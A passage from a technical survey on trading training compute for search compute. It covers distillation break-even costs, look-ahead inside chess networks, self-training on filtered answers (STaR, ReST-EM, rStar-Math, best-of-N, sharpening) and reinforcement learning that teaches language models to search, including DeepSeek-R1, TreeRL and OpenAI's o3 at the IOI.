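The rate compares ratios, so it doesn't show the absolute amounts of computation, which can differ greatly. Suppose training takes 10^16 arithmetic operations and each move's search takes 10^9. Ten times as much training adds 9 × 10^16 operations and saves about 9.3 × 10^8 per move, so the savings exceed the extra training only after nearly 100 million moves.

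Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training, and was surprised that search compute and training compute could replace each other so easily. His explanation for the difference is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might meet.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that AlphaZero agents for Connect Four estimated a position's value less accurately the rarer the position was. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, because an exact solver solved the rare positions faster. In checkers and the board game Oware, where some late-game positions recur very often, the largest networks estimated the value of those positions more accurately but played worse overall.

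A network without search may be least reliable in unfamiliar situations. The 9-million-parameter ChessBench transformer's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces.

Jones measured the rate at which training compute can replace search compute in only one game, on a small board where perfect play is within reach. That figure shouldn't be applied to language models, though for them too, training is done once while search is repeated for every task.

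### When distillation pays for itself

Suppose it costs $50,000 to distil a pipeline into a model. The pipeline costs $2.00 per task and a single call to the trained model costs $0.05. The number of tasks needed to break even is

distillation cost / (pipeline cost per task − single-call cost per task),

which is 50,000 / 1.95, or about 25,600 tasks. Making the single call free would only reduce this to 25,000.

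The trained model's failure rate matters more. If a verifier rejects 20% of its answers and sends those tasks to the pipeline, the average cost per task rises to 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.00, or $0.45, and the break-even point rises to about 32,300 tasks. Without a reliable verifier, some wrong answers get through, and their cost has to be added separately. The $50,000 also has to cover the training examples, and running the pipeline on 10,000 tasks to produce them would cost $20,000.

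The ChessBench figures allow a rough estimate of when distillation recovers the time spent on labelling. In a speed test, the teacher took about 1.53 seconds per move and the largest transformer about 0.06, a saving of 1.47 seconds. Recovering the 8,864 days of labelling would therefore take about 520 million moves, not counting the time spent training the network. This is close to the 530 million positions in the dataset because the teacher takes about as long to label a position as to play a move. Whenever the replacement takes almost no time to run, the labelling time is likewise recovered after about as many new tasks as the pipeline labelled. In this case, the replacement is also 412 points weaker than the teacher.

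### Do the networks look ahead?

A network that plays well in one pass could be relying on learned patterns or working out future moves inside its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that Leela's policy network works out future moves. The network handles each square as a token, so researchers can examine or alter its activations (the numbers its layers compute) square by square.

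In some positions, activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on the network's move. Some attention heads, which carry information between squares, moved it from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe, a small model trained to read the network's activations, correctly predicted the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, as well as signs that the network evaluates more than one line of play. The amount of look-ahead it found varied greatly between positions.

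The 92% applies only to positions where Leela finds a single best line, which are the ones where look-ahead is easiest to detect. The results show that the network can represent future moves and use them. They don't show that it runs a general search, or how much of its strength comes from looking ahead. The network appears to be the same Leela network as in the tournament table, where 400 simulations made the policy network 566 points stronger. (Ruoss and colleagues list it as convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes it as a 15-layer transformer.)

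The number of layers gives only indirect evidence of how much search a network keeps. Ruoss and colleagues varied it while keeping the parameter count fixed, and puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The improvement from 2 to 16 layers would make sense if the network calculated a little further in each layer, but deeper networks can do better for other reasons.

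The network may find a winning move internally and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues describe this happening in tactical puzzles, where the middle layers often arrive at the winning move and the final layer then replaces it with a safer one. Their own starting network, a Leela transformer, ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it got wrong.

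Miłosz and colleagues see this as a drawback of imitating a search. The visit shares used as training targets are only a rough guide to the best move for a player without search, and such a player also reaches positions that differ from those in the training games. They therefore trained the network further on games it played against itself using a single pass per move, with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 training steps, its puzzle accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its accuracy on forced mates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 Elo points in play. The self-play training mostly promoted moves that the original network had ranked second or third, and it recovered no solution that the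 original network had given a probability below about 5%.

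## Self-training on a language model's own filtered answers

Tree search suits board games because each position has a short list of legal moves and the rules determine who won. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and language has no rules for scoring an unfinished solution. The self-training methods of 2022 and 2023 therefore did not use tree search. The model wrote whole solutions, a program kept those with correct answers, and the model trained on them.

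A round has four steps:

1. The model writes one or more solutions, including its reasoning, to every problem in a training set.
2. A verifier checks each final answer against an answer key or unit tests, and the program discards the failures.
3. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, raises the probability of the solutions that remain.
4. The fine-tuned model attempts all the problems again.

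Self-training on filtered answers is expert iteration with a weaker expert. The apprentice is the model writing one solution, and the expert is the same model with an answer key, which is unavailable after training, and often several tries. The feedback is much coarser than in AlphaZero, where the search produces a graded target for every move. The verifier only accepts or rejects a whole solution, so fine-tuning reinforces every line of an accepted solution, including any mistakes.

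### STaR and rationalisation

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They started with about ten worked examples in the prompt and a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning. GPT-J wrote one solution per question, always choosing the most probable next token. In each round they fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the newly collected solutions, rather than the previous round's model, because continually training one model risked overfitting.

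A model that trains only on its successes learns nothing from the problems it fails, so the loop stops once it solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with rationalisation, in which the program put the correct answer to each failed question in the prompt and asked the model to justify it. For example, one question was where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the answer "grocery cart", the model could reason backwards from it. The program then removed the hint from the training example, so GPT-J trained as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

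With prompting alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit addition problems right. One round with rationalisation raised that to 32%. Without rationalisation, GPT-J generally had to get good at sums of one length before it improved on the next. After 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without written steps.

The other tests were CommonsenseQA, which has five-way multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

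| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model 30 times its size that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. Training went much less well on GSM8K, where it took 36 rounds, plus ten more with rationalisation, and the final model had learned from only 28.7% of the training problems. Rationalisation supplied 0.5% of them. The starting model also has to be good enough to produce some correct solutions, and GPT-2 could not get the loop started even on addition.

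### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a simpler version, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They dropped rationalisation because in early trials it produced many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from the coding dataset APPS. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data.

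Expectation-maximisation is a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. In ReST-EM the missing part is the solution, since the training set supplies only problems and a way to check answers. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to solution y, and r(y) for the reward, which is 1 if y passes the check and 0 if it fails. The aim is to raise log Σ p(y) · r(y), the log of the model's success rate on the problem. For any distribution q over correct solutions,

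log Σ p(y) · r(y) ≥ −KL(q, p),

where KL measures how far q is from p. The expectation step chooses the q that makes the two sides equal, which is proportional to r(y) · p(y). The maximisation step then fits the model to q.

Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 4% by algebra and 1% by a geometric argument. The expectation step drops the wrong answers and rescales the rest, so q assigns 80% probability to algebra and 20% to geometry. Sampling answers and filtering out the wrong ones draws from q without calculating it. If the maximisation step fitted q perfectly, the model would solve this problem every time after one round and still use both methods in the same proportions.

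Real fine-tuning falls well short of that, and the mathematical guarantee of improvement covers only the training problems. On MATH, the largest PaLM 2 model scored 41% on the test set after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Most of its 6.34-percentage-point gain came in the first round. Collecting three times as many solutions and training once gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of problems.

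The original PaLM 2 model scored 44.0% when it wrote 64 solutions and a program took the most common answer. The trained model came within about two points of that with one solution. The training data didn't come from this vote, so the comparison doesn't measure retained gain. Applying the same vote to the trained model raised its score to 48.8%, so sampling still helped after training.

In a separate test with about 5,000 problems and one solution for each, PaLM 2 improved more when trained on its own solutions than on human-written ones. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because its own solutions are closer to what it would already write. But a smaller PaLM 2 model did better when trained on the large model's solutions than on its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the problems.

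### rStar-Math: searching over steps

Filtering on the final answer doesn't show which steps in a solution were good. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brought back Monte Carlo tree search to identify them. Each move in the tree is one step of a solution, written as a sentence of explanation and a piece of Python code. The system runs that code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the step if it fails to execute.

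Each finished solution scores +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and the program adds this score to every step on the path. After many simulations, steps that usually lead to correct answers have high values. The values are too noisy to rank two good steps, but they separate good steps from bad ones fairly reliably. Guan and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the process preference model, to score the better step in a pair higher. For each position, they paired the two highest-valued next steps that led to correct answers with the two lowest-valued ones that led to wrong answers. From the third round, this model guided the search, much as the value network does in AlphaZero.

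After four rounds of training on 747,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH had risen from 58.8% to 89.4% with eight search trajectories per problem, and to 90.0% with 64. Both higher scores come from a pipeline in which the trained model proposes steps and the preference model chooses among them, so they don't measure the trained model's performance in a single call. A much larger DeepSeek model produced the training data for the first round, although the system's developers describe it as working without distillation from superior models. The three smaller models in the study also learned from the 7-billion-parameter model's final solutions.

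More rounds of step search don't always help. *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, a 2024 paper on a similar loop, reports that a third round slightly raised overall test accuracy but lowered accuracy on the easier problems, so the researchers stopped there.

### What replaced these methods

STaR, ReST-EM and rStar-Math are now mainly of historical interest as recipes for the strongest models. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, as the dominant methods in current training. These still sample solutions and often use the same verifiers, as in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but they update the model continually and draw new solutions from the latest version. The filtered loop discards wrong solutions, whereas PPO and GRPO also learn from them by comparing each attempt with an expected score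 and making the worse ones less likely.

Recent work still uses STaR as a component and a point of comparison. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) extends STaR's bootstrapping from individual solutions to strategies for reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and reports that STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

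### Distilling best-of-N

The loop above needs answers that are plainly right or wrong, but best-of-N distillation works with any verifier that can rank answers. It trains the model to produce in one sample the kind of answer that the verifier would rank highest among N samples.

The target is a definite probability distribution. Let F(y) be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, one of the N samples must be y and the other N − 1 must score lower. If no two answers tie, the winner's distribution is therefore

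p_N(y) = N · F(y)^(N−1) · p(y).

This also determines how far the target is from the base model. The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the log of p_N(y)/p(y), which is log N + (N − 1) · log F(y). A random answer's F is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest of N such numbers has an average log of −1/N. So

KL(p_N, p) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula gives an upper limit. It grows slowly: quadrupling N adds less than 1.4 nats.

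Suppose the verifier is perfect and the base model is right with probability p. The winner's success rate is then pass@k with k = N:

| Samples, N | Upper limit on KL (nats) | Winner correct, p = 0.05 | Winner correct, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.0004 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.56 | 0.0016 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.96 | 0.0064 |

With p = 0.05 and N = 16, a model that learned the target exactly would raise its single-sample success rate from 5% to 56%. If the verifier reports only right or wrong, many answers tie, and the actual divergence is about 1.01 nats. With p = 0.0001, drawing 16 samples on each of 10,000 problems would produce a correct answer to about 16 of them. The filtered loop would discard nearly the whole dataset, while best-of-N distillation would keep it and train the model on wrong answers, because it selects the best answer from every batch even if all of them are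 wrong.

The simplest way to learn the target is to fine-tune on the winning answers. This minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p_N, p′), between the target p_N and the model in training, p′. The forward divergence penalises p′ heavily for missing answers that the target sometimes gives. The backward divergence, KL(p′, p_N), penalises p′ for giving answers that the target almost never gives. *BOND* (2024) trains on a weighted sum of the two, the Jeffreys divergence. In tests with N = 4 and N = 16, an equal mix reduced both divergences. The equal mix also raised the rank of the model's answers about as much as the backward divergence alone, and significantly more than the forward divergence alone.

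### Sharpening: improvement without an answer key

In some self-training, the model scores its own answers without an outside verifier. This adds no new information, so it isn't obvious why it should help. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the benefit as a saving in computation. A model may give a good answer a higher probability than any other and still rarely produce it, because finding the most probable answer is harder than scoring one already written.

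Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it chooses evenly among ten endings, and after "B" it uses one particular ending 90% of the time. The most probable complete answer starts with "B" and has probability 0.36, while each answer that starts with "A" has probability 0.06. Picking the most probable token at each step leads to "A" and misses that answer. Sampling several complete answers and comparing their probabilities would usually find it.

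Huang and colleagues call training towards such answers "sharpening". In their main analysis, an answer's score is its log-probability under the base model. A sharpened model gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to the base model's most probable answer on all but a fraction ε of prompts. They prove that if δ is below one half, choosing the most probable token at each step is certain to find that answer on those prompts, because it has more than half of the total probability.

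How much sampling this takes depends on what they call coverage:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y*),

where y* is the most probable answer. For a single prompt, 1/p(y*) is the number of samples it takes on average to draw y* once. It is about 2.8 in the example above and 10,000 if p(y*) is 0.0001. A few prompts with very improbable best answers can make C huge.

Consider fine-tuning on best-of-N winners, with n prompts and N samples for each. Up to constants, the share of prompts on which sharpening fails is at most

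log(M/ρ) / (δ · n) + C · log(2/δ) / N,

with probability at least 1 − ρ. M is the number of models that training could choose from. The first term shrinks with more prompts and the second with more samples per prompt, so extra prompts can't make up for samples that never contain the best answer. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method limited to sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C in the worst case. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can get around this limit, but only under further assumptions about the model.

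The proof also assumes that the trained model can represent the best-of-N distribution. This assumption is easier to justify for many parallel attempts than for a long chain of dependent steps, and Huang and colleagues apply their result only to parallel attempts.

Under the theory, self-training produces more probable answers, which are useful only if they also tend to be better. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. Picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, and fine-tuning on the selected answers also produced a clear improvement for a subset of the models and tasks. If a model is confident in a wrong answer, the same procedure makes it more confident in that answer.

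### What goes wrong

A filter that checks only the final answer will accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 30% right by reasoning and 14% by luck, so nearly a third of the accepted solutions contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer. Zelikman and colleagues found accepted solutions that merely asserted that the answer had the required property. When they sampled at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, they got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and on addition the written steps became meaningless. Singh and colleagues sampled with some randomness and still made gains, though with far larger models.

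Training did improve some of the reasoning. In a small study by Zelikman and colleagues, 20 crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. rStar-Math's code check removes some bad steps, but a step with the wrong formula can pass because its code still runs. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) still lists spurious reasoning and unreliable self-checking among the recurring failures of language models.

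Verifier errors do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also 5% of wrong ones, perhaps because its unit tests miss a particular bug. If the model is right half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right 5% of the time, only 51% are. A model that learned these accepted answers perfectly would pass the same verifier every time and be wrong in 49% of cases. Further rounds couldn't correct it, since the verifier would reject nothing. A developer can fix this in a pipeline by replacing the verifier, but once a model has learned the errors, removing them means training it again on clean data.

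The loop can also narrow the range of solutions. In exact expectation-maximisation, correct methods keep their relative frequencies, but a real dataset holds only a few solutions per problem. If 1% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use an unusual method, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time. Sharpening trains the model towards a single answer per prompt, which would leave later rounds of sampling with nothing new to find. PaLM 2 did not show this loss on MATH, where its pass@k after ReST-EM was higher than the base model's at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, though the lead was typically largest at k = 1. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning preserves that advantage at large k.

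## Teaching a language model to search in its own written reasoning

Filtered solutions, such as those used in STaR, tend to go straight from the problem to the answer. They give a model little practice at abandoning a bad line of work and returning to an earlier point, which a tree search does constantly. A developer can provide that practice by training the model to imitate searches that a program has written out as text. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to search without such examples, because searching helps it reach correct answers. In both cases, the trained model searches within one long generation.

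### How a tree becomes text

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6 and 9 and the target is 30. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another, and a written record of it might read:

> Start with 4, 6, 9. Try 4 + 6 = 10, leaving 9 and 10. 10 + 9 = 19, wrong. 10 − 9 = 1, wrong. 10 × 9 = 90, wrong. Go back to 4, 6, 9. Try 9 − 4 = 5, leaving 5 and 6. 5 × 6 = 30, solved.

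The record of the search has to present a branching tree as a single sequence of text. A search program keeps its unexplored positions in memory, but the model has only the problem and what it has already written. The record therefore names the position the search returns to ("Go back to 4, 6, 9") and repeats the numbers left after each step. In training, the model learns to predict every token of the record, including the failed attempts and the decisions to give up on them.

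A record of the solution alone would be "9 − 4 = 5, 5 × 6 = 30". To write that, a model must pick the right first step before working out where any step leads. A model that writes out its search can recover from a bad first step, but it needs more tokens. If a puzzle takes four steps with six options at each, the full tree has 1,554 nodes below the starting point. At ten tokens per node, the whole tree would take about 15,500 tokens, compared with 40 for the solution.

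### Searchformer and Stream of Search

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Searchformer in 2024. They used A*, a standard planning algorithm that always extends the partial path with the lowest sum of length so far and estimated distance to the goal. They wrote out its search as text, listing each position A* added to its candidates and each one it removed to explore, followed by the final plan. The tasks were mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares.

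A transformer first learned to imitate these records. It then wrote several searches for each training puzzle, and the researchers trained it on the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan. This is STaR's filtered loop with an added preference for short searches. The final model found an optimal plan for 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles, using up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had first imitated. Models trained to write the plan directly did worse, even with five to ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data.

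Searchformer writes several tokens for each search step, and each token takes a forward pass, while the A* program does a few simple operations per step. Searchformer's fewer steps therefore don't mean it uses less computation.

*Stream of Search*, by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), trained a small transformer from scratch on records of simple hand-written solvers searching for solutions to the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The records included many searches that never reached the target. The model solved about 51% of new puzzles, compared with about 26% for the same kind of model trained only on correct solutions. The search records were presumably more useful because they taught a procedure that the model could apply to a new puzzle.

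After the model had learned to search by imitating hand-written solvers, Gandhi and colleagues trained it further on its own results, using STaR and a form of reinforcement learning. The improved models solved 36% of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the hand-written solvers could solve.

### From board games to mathematics

Both of these models were trained only on puzzles. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* tests whether records of board-game searches can improve a general language model, even at mathematics. The researchers trained a game-playing network related to AlphaZero on each of four games: Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess. At each position they used, the network ran a Monte Carlo tree search with 50 simulations.

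The resulting text describes only a small part of the tree. A program replays the move the search chose and the most-visited alternative in the game, then describes in words what happens. It may also follow one reply by the opponent. It compares the two moves only if the search valued the chosen one clearly higher or if the chosen one's replay ended better. Visit counts and values determine what goes into the text but never appear in it. About a fifth of the 15,600 examples instead ask questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

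Ordinary fine-tuning on this text worked less well than on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer after being given only the board. A frozen copy of the model also receives the search text, and training moves the model's probabilities for each token towards the copy's. The model therefore gets guidance on the text it writes itself, including its mistakes, whereas fine-tuning trains it only on the expert's text.

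A control used the same self-distillation method with examples from a simple rule-based player that did no search. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, were:

| Training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Wins on held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% |
| Fine-tuning on search text | 30.3 | 20% |
| Self-distillation without search | 33.9 | 35% |
| Self-distillation with search text | 36.6 | 45% |

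The control reproduced 9.8 points of the 12.5-point gain in mathematics and two-thirds of the gain in wins. The search therefore accounts for at most 2.7 points in mathematics, and even that is uncertain because the two sets of examples also came from different positions. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the shared gain may come from learning to reason briefly and answer in the requested form. Before training, only 65% of its attempted moves were legal.

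The other models gained much less in mathematics, 3.1 points at most. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, where it already writes long reasoning, went from 74.9 to 75.0. Its win rate in games rose from 53.7% to 62.7%, compared with 55.8% for the control, so the search text seems to have helped more with games than with mathematics. The headline mathematics score of 36.6 also depends on the evaluation set-up, as the same settings scored 31.9 in tuning runs that used a different one.

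More varied games helped. Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average reached 39.2 after it was trained on games with altered rules, such as Connect Four with a locked column.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no search records, only problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, one of the two dominant algorithms named earlier, samples a group of G answers y₁, …, y_G to the same problem, with rewards r₁, …, r_G. Its update raises

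(1/G) Σ Aᵢ · log p(yᵢ), where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if below. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference model. PPO, the other dominant algorithm, trains a separate network to predict the expected score, while GRPO uses the group's average.

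If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical, so the problem provides no training signal.

The formula can reward checking and backtracking even though it has no term for either. Suppose a model's first attempt is right 40% of the time, and 5% of its answers include a check of the result. The check leaves correct results unchanged and catches half of the wrong ones. When it catches one, the model tries again and is right 40% of the time. Answers with a check then succeed 52% of the time, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52. In a large group, their average advantage is about +0.23, while answers without a check average about −0.01. Training therefore makes checks more common,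 although the verifier does not test for them.

For training to reinforce checking, the model must already check its work occasionally, since training can't reward behavior the model never samples. Internet text contains many examples of people correcting themselves, so a pretrained model has some tendency to do the same. Checking must also help on average. If it often replaced correct results with wrong ones, training would make it rarer.

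Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so, as in the filtered loop, training also reinforces the failed attempts within a successful answer. This helps the model learn to search, because it isn't penalized for a dead end it recovers from, but it also reinforces pointless detours. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this coarse credit assignment as a cause of unstable training in agents that work over many steps.

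### DeepSeek-R1 and its failed tree search

DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration in January 2025. It applied GRPO to its large base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right output format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one answer per problem. Voting over 64 answers per problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, so an outside pipeline still helped considerably.

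As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches, sometimes after writing "wait". The main model, DeepSeek-R1, started with a few thousand worked examples, largely because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The evidence that a model can learn to search without demonstrations therefore comes from R1-Zero.

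DeepSeek also tried a method closer to AlphaZero. Its researchers divided answers into smaller parts, used a value model to guide a Monte Carlo tree search over them, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. They reported two obstacles. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so they had to limit how far each node could expand, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and a good value model was hard to train. They concluded that the search could help at test time but that using it for repeated self-improvement remained a major challenge.

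This was one company's attempt, and rStar-Math made a similar loop work for four rounds with much smaller models. The model guiding its search only had to rank steps, which avoids some of the difficulty of estimating their exact values.

### Putting the tree back into training

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) brought tree search back to reinforcement learning without a separate value model. The method first generates six complete answers to a problem. In each answer, it finds the two tokens the model was least certain about and generates two new endings from each of those points. This produces 30 answers for about the same number of generated tokens as 16 independent ones, because the new endings share their beginnings with existing answers. Common branching points included "but", "since" and "wait".

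The tree also gives each step its own score. The value V of a step is the share of answers passing through it that turn out correct. Its reward is

[(V − V_root) + (V − V_parent)] / √n,

where V_root is the share of all answers that are correct, V_parent is the value of the preceding step, and n is the number of answers that contain the step. Suppose 40% of all answers are correct, as are 50% of those that pass through the preceding step. Four answers contain the step in question, and three of them are correct. Its reward is (0.35 + 0.25)/2, or 0.30. The division by √n keeps shared beginnings, which occur in many answers, from dominating the update.

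The researchers tested each model on a single answer per problem, without search. On six mathematics and programming benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 36.0% before reinforcement learning, 41.6% after training with independent samples and 44.5% after training with trees. The tree method also scored higher with two other models, by 2.1 and 1.3 points.

Most of the benefit may come from the extra answers. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 answers but kept the scores for individual steps, the average fell by 3.2 points, to slightly below the result for independent samples. The method also takes about twice as long to generate answers, because the branches have to wait for the first answers to finish, so equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal training time.

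Ji and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that use a search engine. Their tree splits only between complete steps, each consisting of a thought, a tool call and its result. Sharing the early steps saves tool calls as well as tokens, so the same budget allows about 1.5 times as many attempts.

Branching also distorts training unless the method corrects for it. If one beginning has 15 extra endings, a naive update counts that part of the tree far too heavily. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, measured this distortion on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The relative error in the average update grew from 0.125 without branching to 0.488 with 15 extra endings, but stayed near 0.125 when they gave each branch a proportionate weight. Their full method beat PPO, which uses no tree, by a modest 0.72 to 2.32 percentage points on four Qwen3 models, again tested without search.

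### OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* makes the most direct comparison between a hand-built pipeline and search learned through reinforcement learning. It reports how two systems did on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Each problem has several subtasks and allows 50 submissions.

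The earlier system, o1-ioi, was OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming and an elaborate pipeline around it:

1. The pipeline split each problem into subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each. (OpenAI gives this number per subtask in its description of the method but per problem in its account of the contest.)
2. The model wrote programs to generate random test inputs and other programs to check that the inputs were valid. The pipeline kept 256 inputs per subtask, each accepted by at least 75% of the checkers.
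3. It ran the candidate programs on these inputs and put those with identical outputs into the same cluster.
4. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring model and the programs' test results, with a penalty for each program it had already submitted from a cluster. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

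In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. Fifty random picks from the same samples would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written many correct programs that the pipeline did not select. Selection closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between the score from random picks and the score with 10,000 submissions.

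OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. With 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored 395.64:

| | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One per subtask | One per problem |
| Samples | 10,000 per subtask | 1,024 per problem |
| Extra tests | Pipeline runs model-written tests on all candidates | Model writes and runs tests while reasoning |
| Selection | Clusters, learned scores and tuned penalties | The 50 samples that used the most computation |
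| Score with 50 submissions | 213 | 395.64 |

Without being told to, o3 often wrote a second program to check its answer. The second program tried every possibility by brute force, so it was slow but easy to get right. In one example, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters, ran both programs on them and compared the outputs. When o3 found a mismatch, it could fix the first, faster program before submitting an answer. The o1-ioi pipeline compared programs in a similar way, but could only do so after the model had finished writing them.

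Part of the pipeline remained outside o3, which still needed a tool to run its code and a rule to choose its 50 submissions. The rule was to favor samples with more reasoning, without examining the programs. This worked well enough when many of the samples were good.

OpenAI measured each part of the older pipeline separately on the contest site Codeforces. The o1-ioi model was rated 1807 without its selection strategy. The full strategy raised its rating by 407 points to 2214, and 285 of those points came from the simplest filter, which rejected programs that failed the public tests. An early version of o3 reached 2724, a further gain of 510 points, more than the entire pipeline had added.

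OpenAI attributes the result to reinforcement learning at a larger scale. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of o3's self-made checks, because o3 also had more training and newer data. OpenAI did not publish a score for o3 without its checks, or for o1-ioi with o3's simple selection rule. The olympiad result was also retrospective, though OpenAI says the contest took place after o3's training data ended and that a search found none of the problems in the data.

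### When transformers can learn to search

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that reinforcement learning teaches a transformer to search in a simple setting. An agent looks for a goal at the end of one branch of a hidden tree. At each step, it sees which node it has reached and whether that node is a dead end, and it can move to one of k children or back up to the parent. It gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and repeating a move from the same node ends the attempt.

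A very small transformer provably learns depth-first search in this setting. One attention head tracks which moves the agent has already tried at the current node, and the other detects dead ends and makes the agent backtrack.

An agent trained only on trees with one level of branching learns to leave a dead end and to avoid repeating itself, but not to go back further after trying all the children of a node. Its success rate on a tree of depth l therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k^(l−1), where k is the number of children per node. Further training on trees of depth two teaches it to go back further, and it then succeeds almost every time on deeper trees, up to a depth limit fixed in advance. The proven bound on training time grows exponentially with that limit. In simulations with three children per node, the trained agent also handled trees of depth four.

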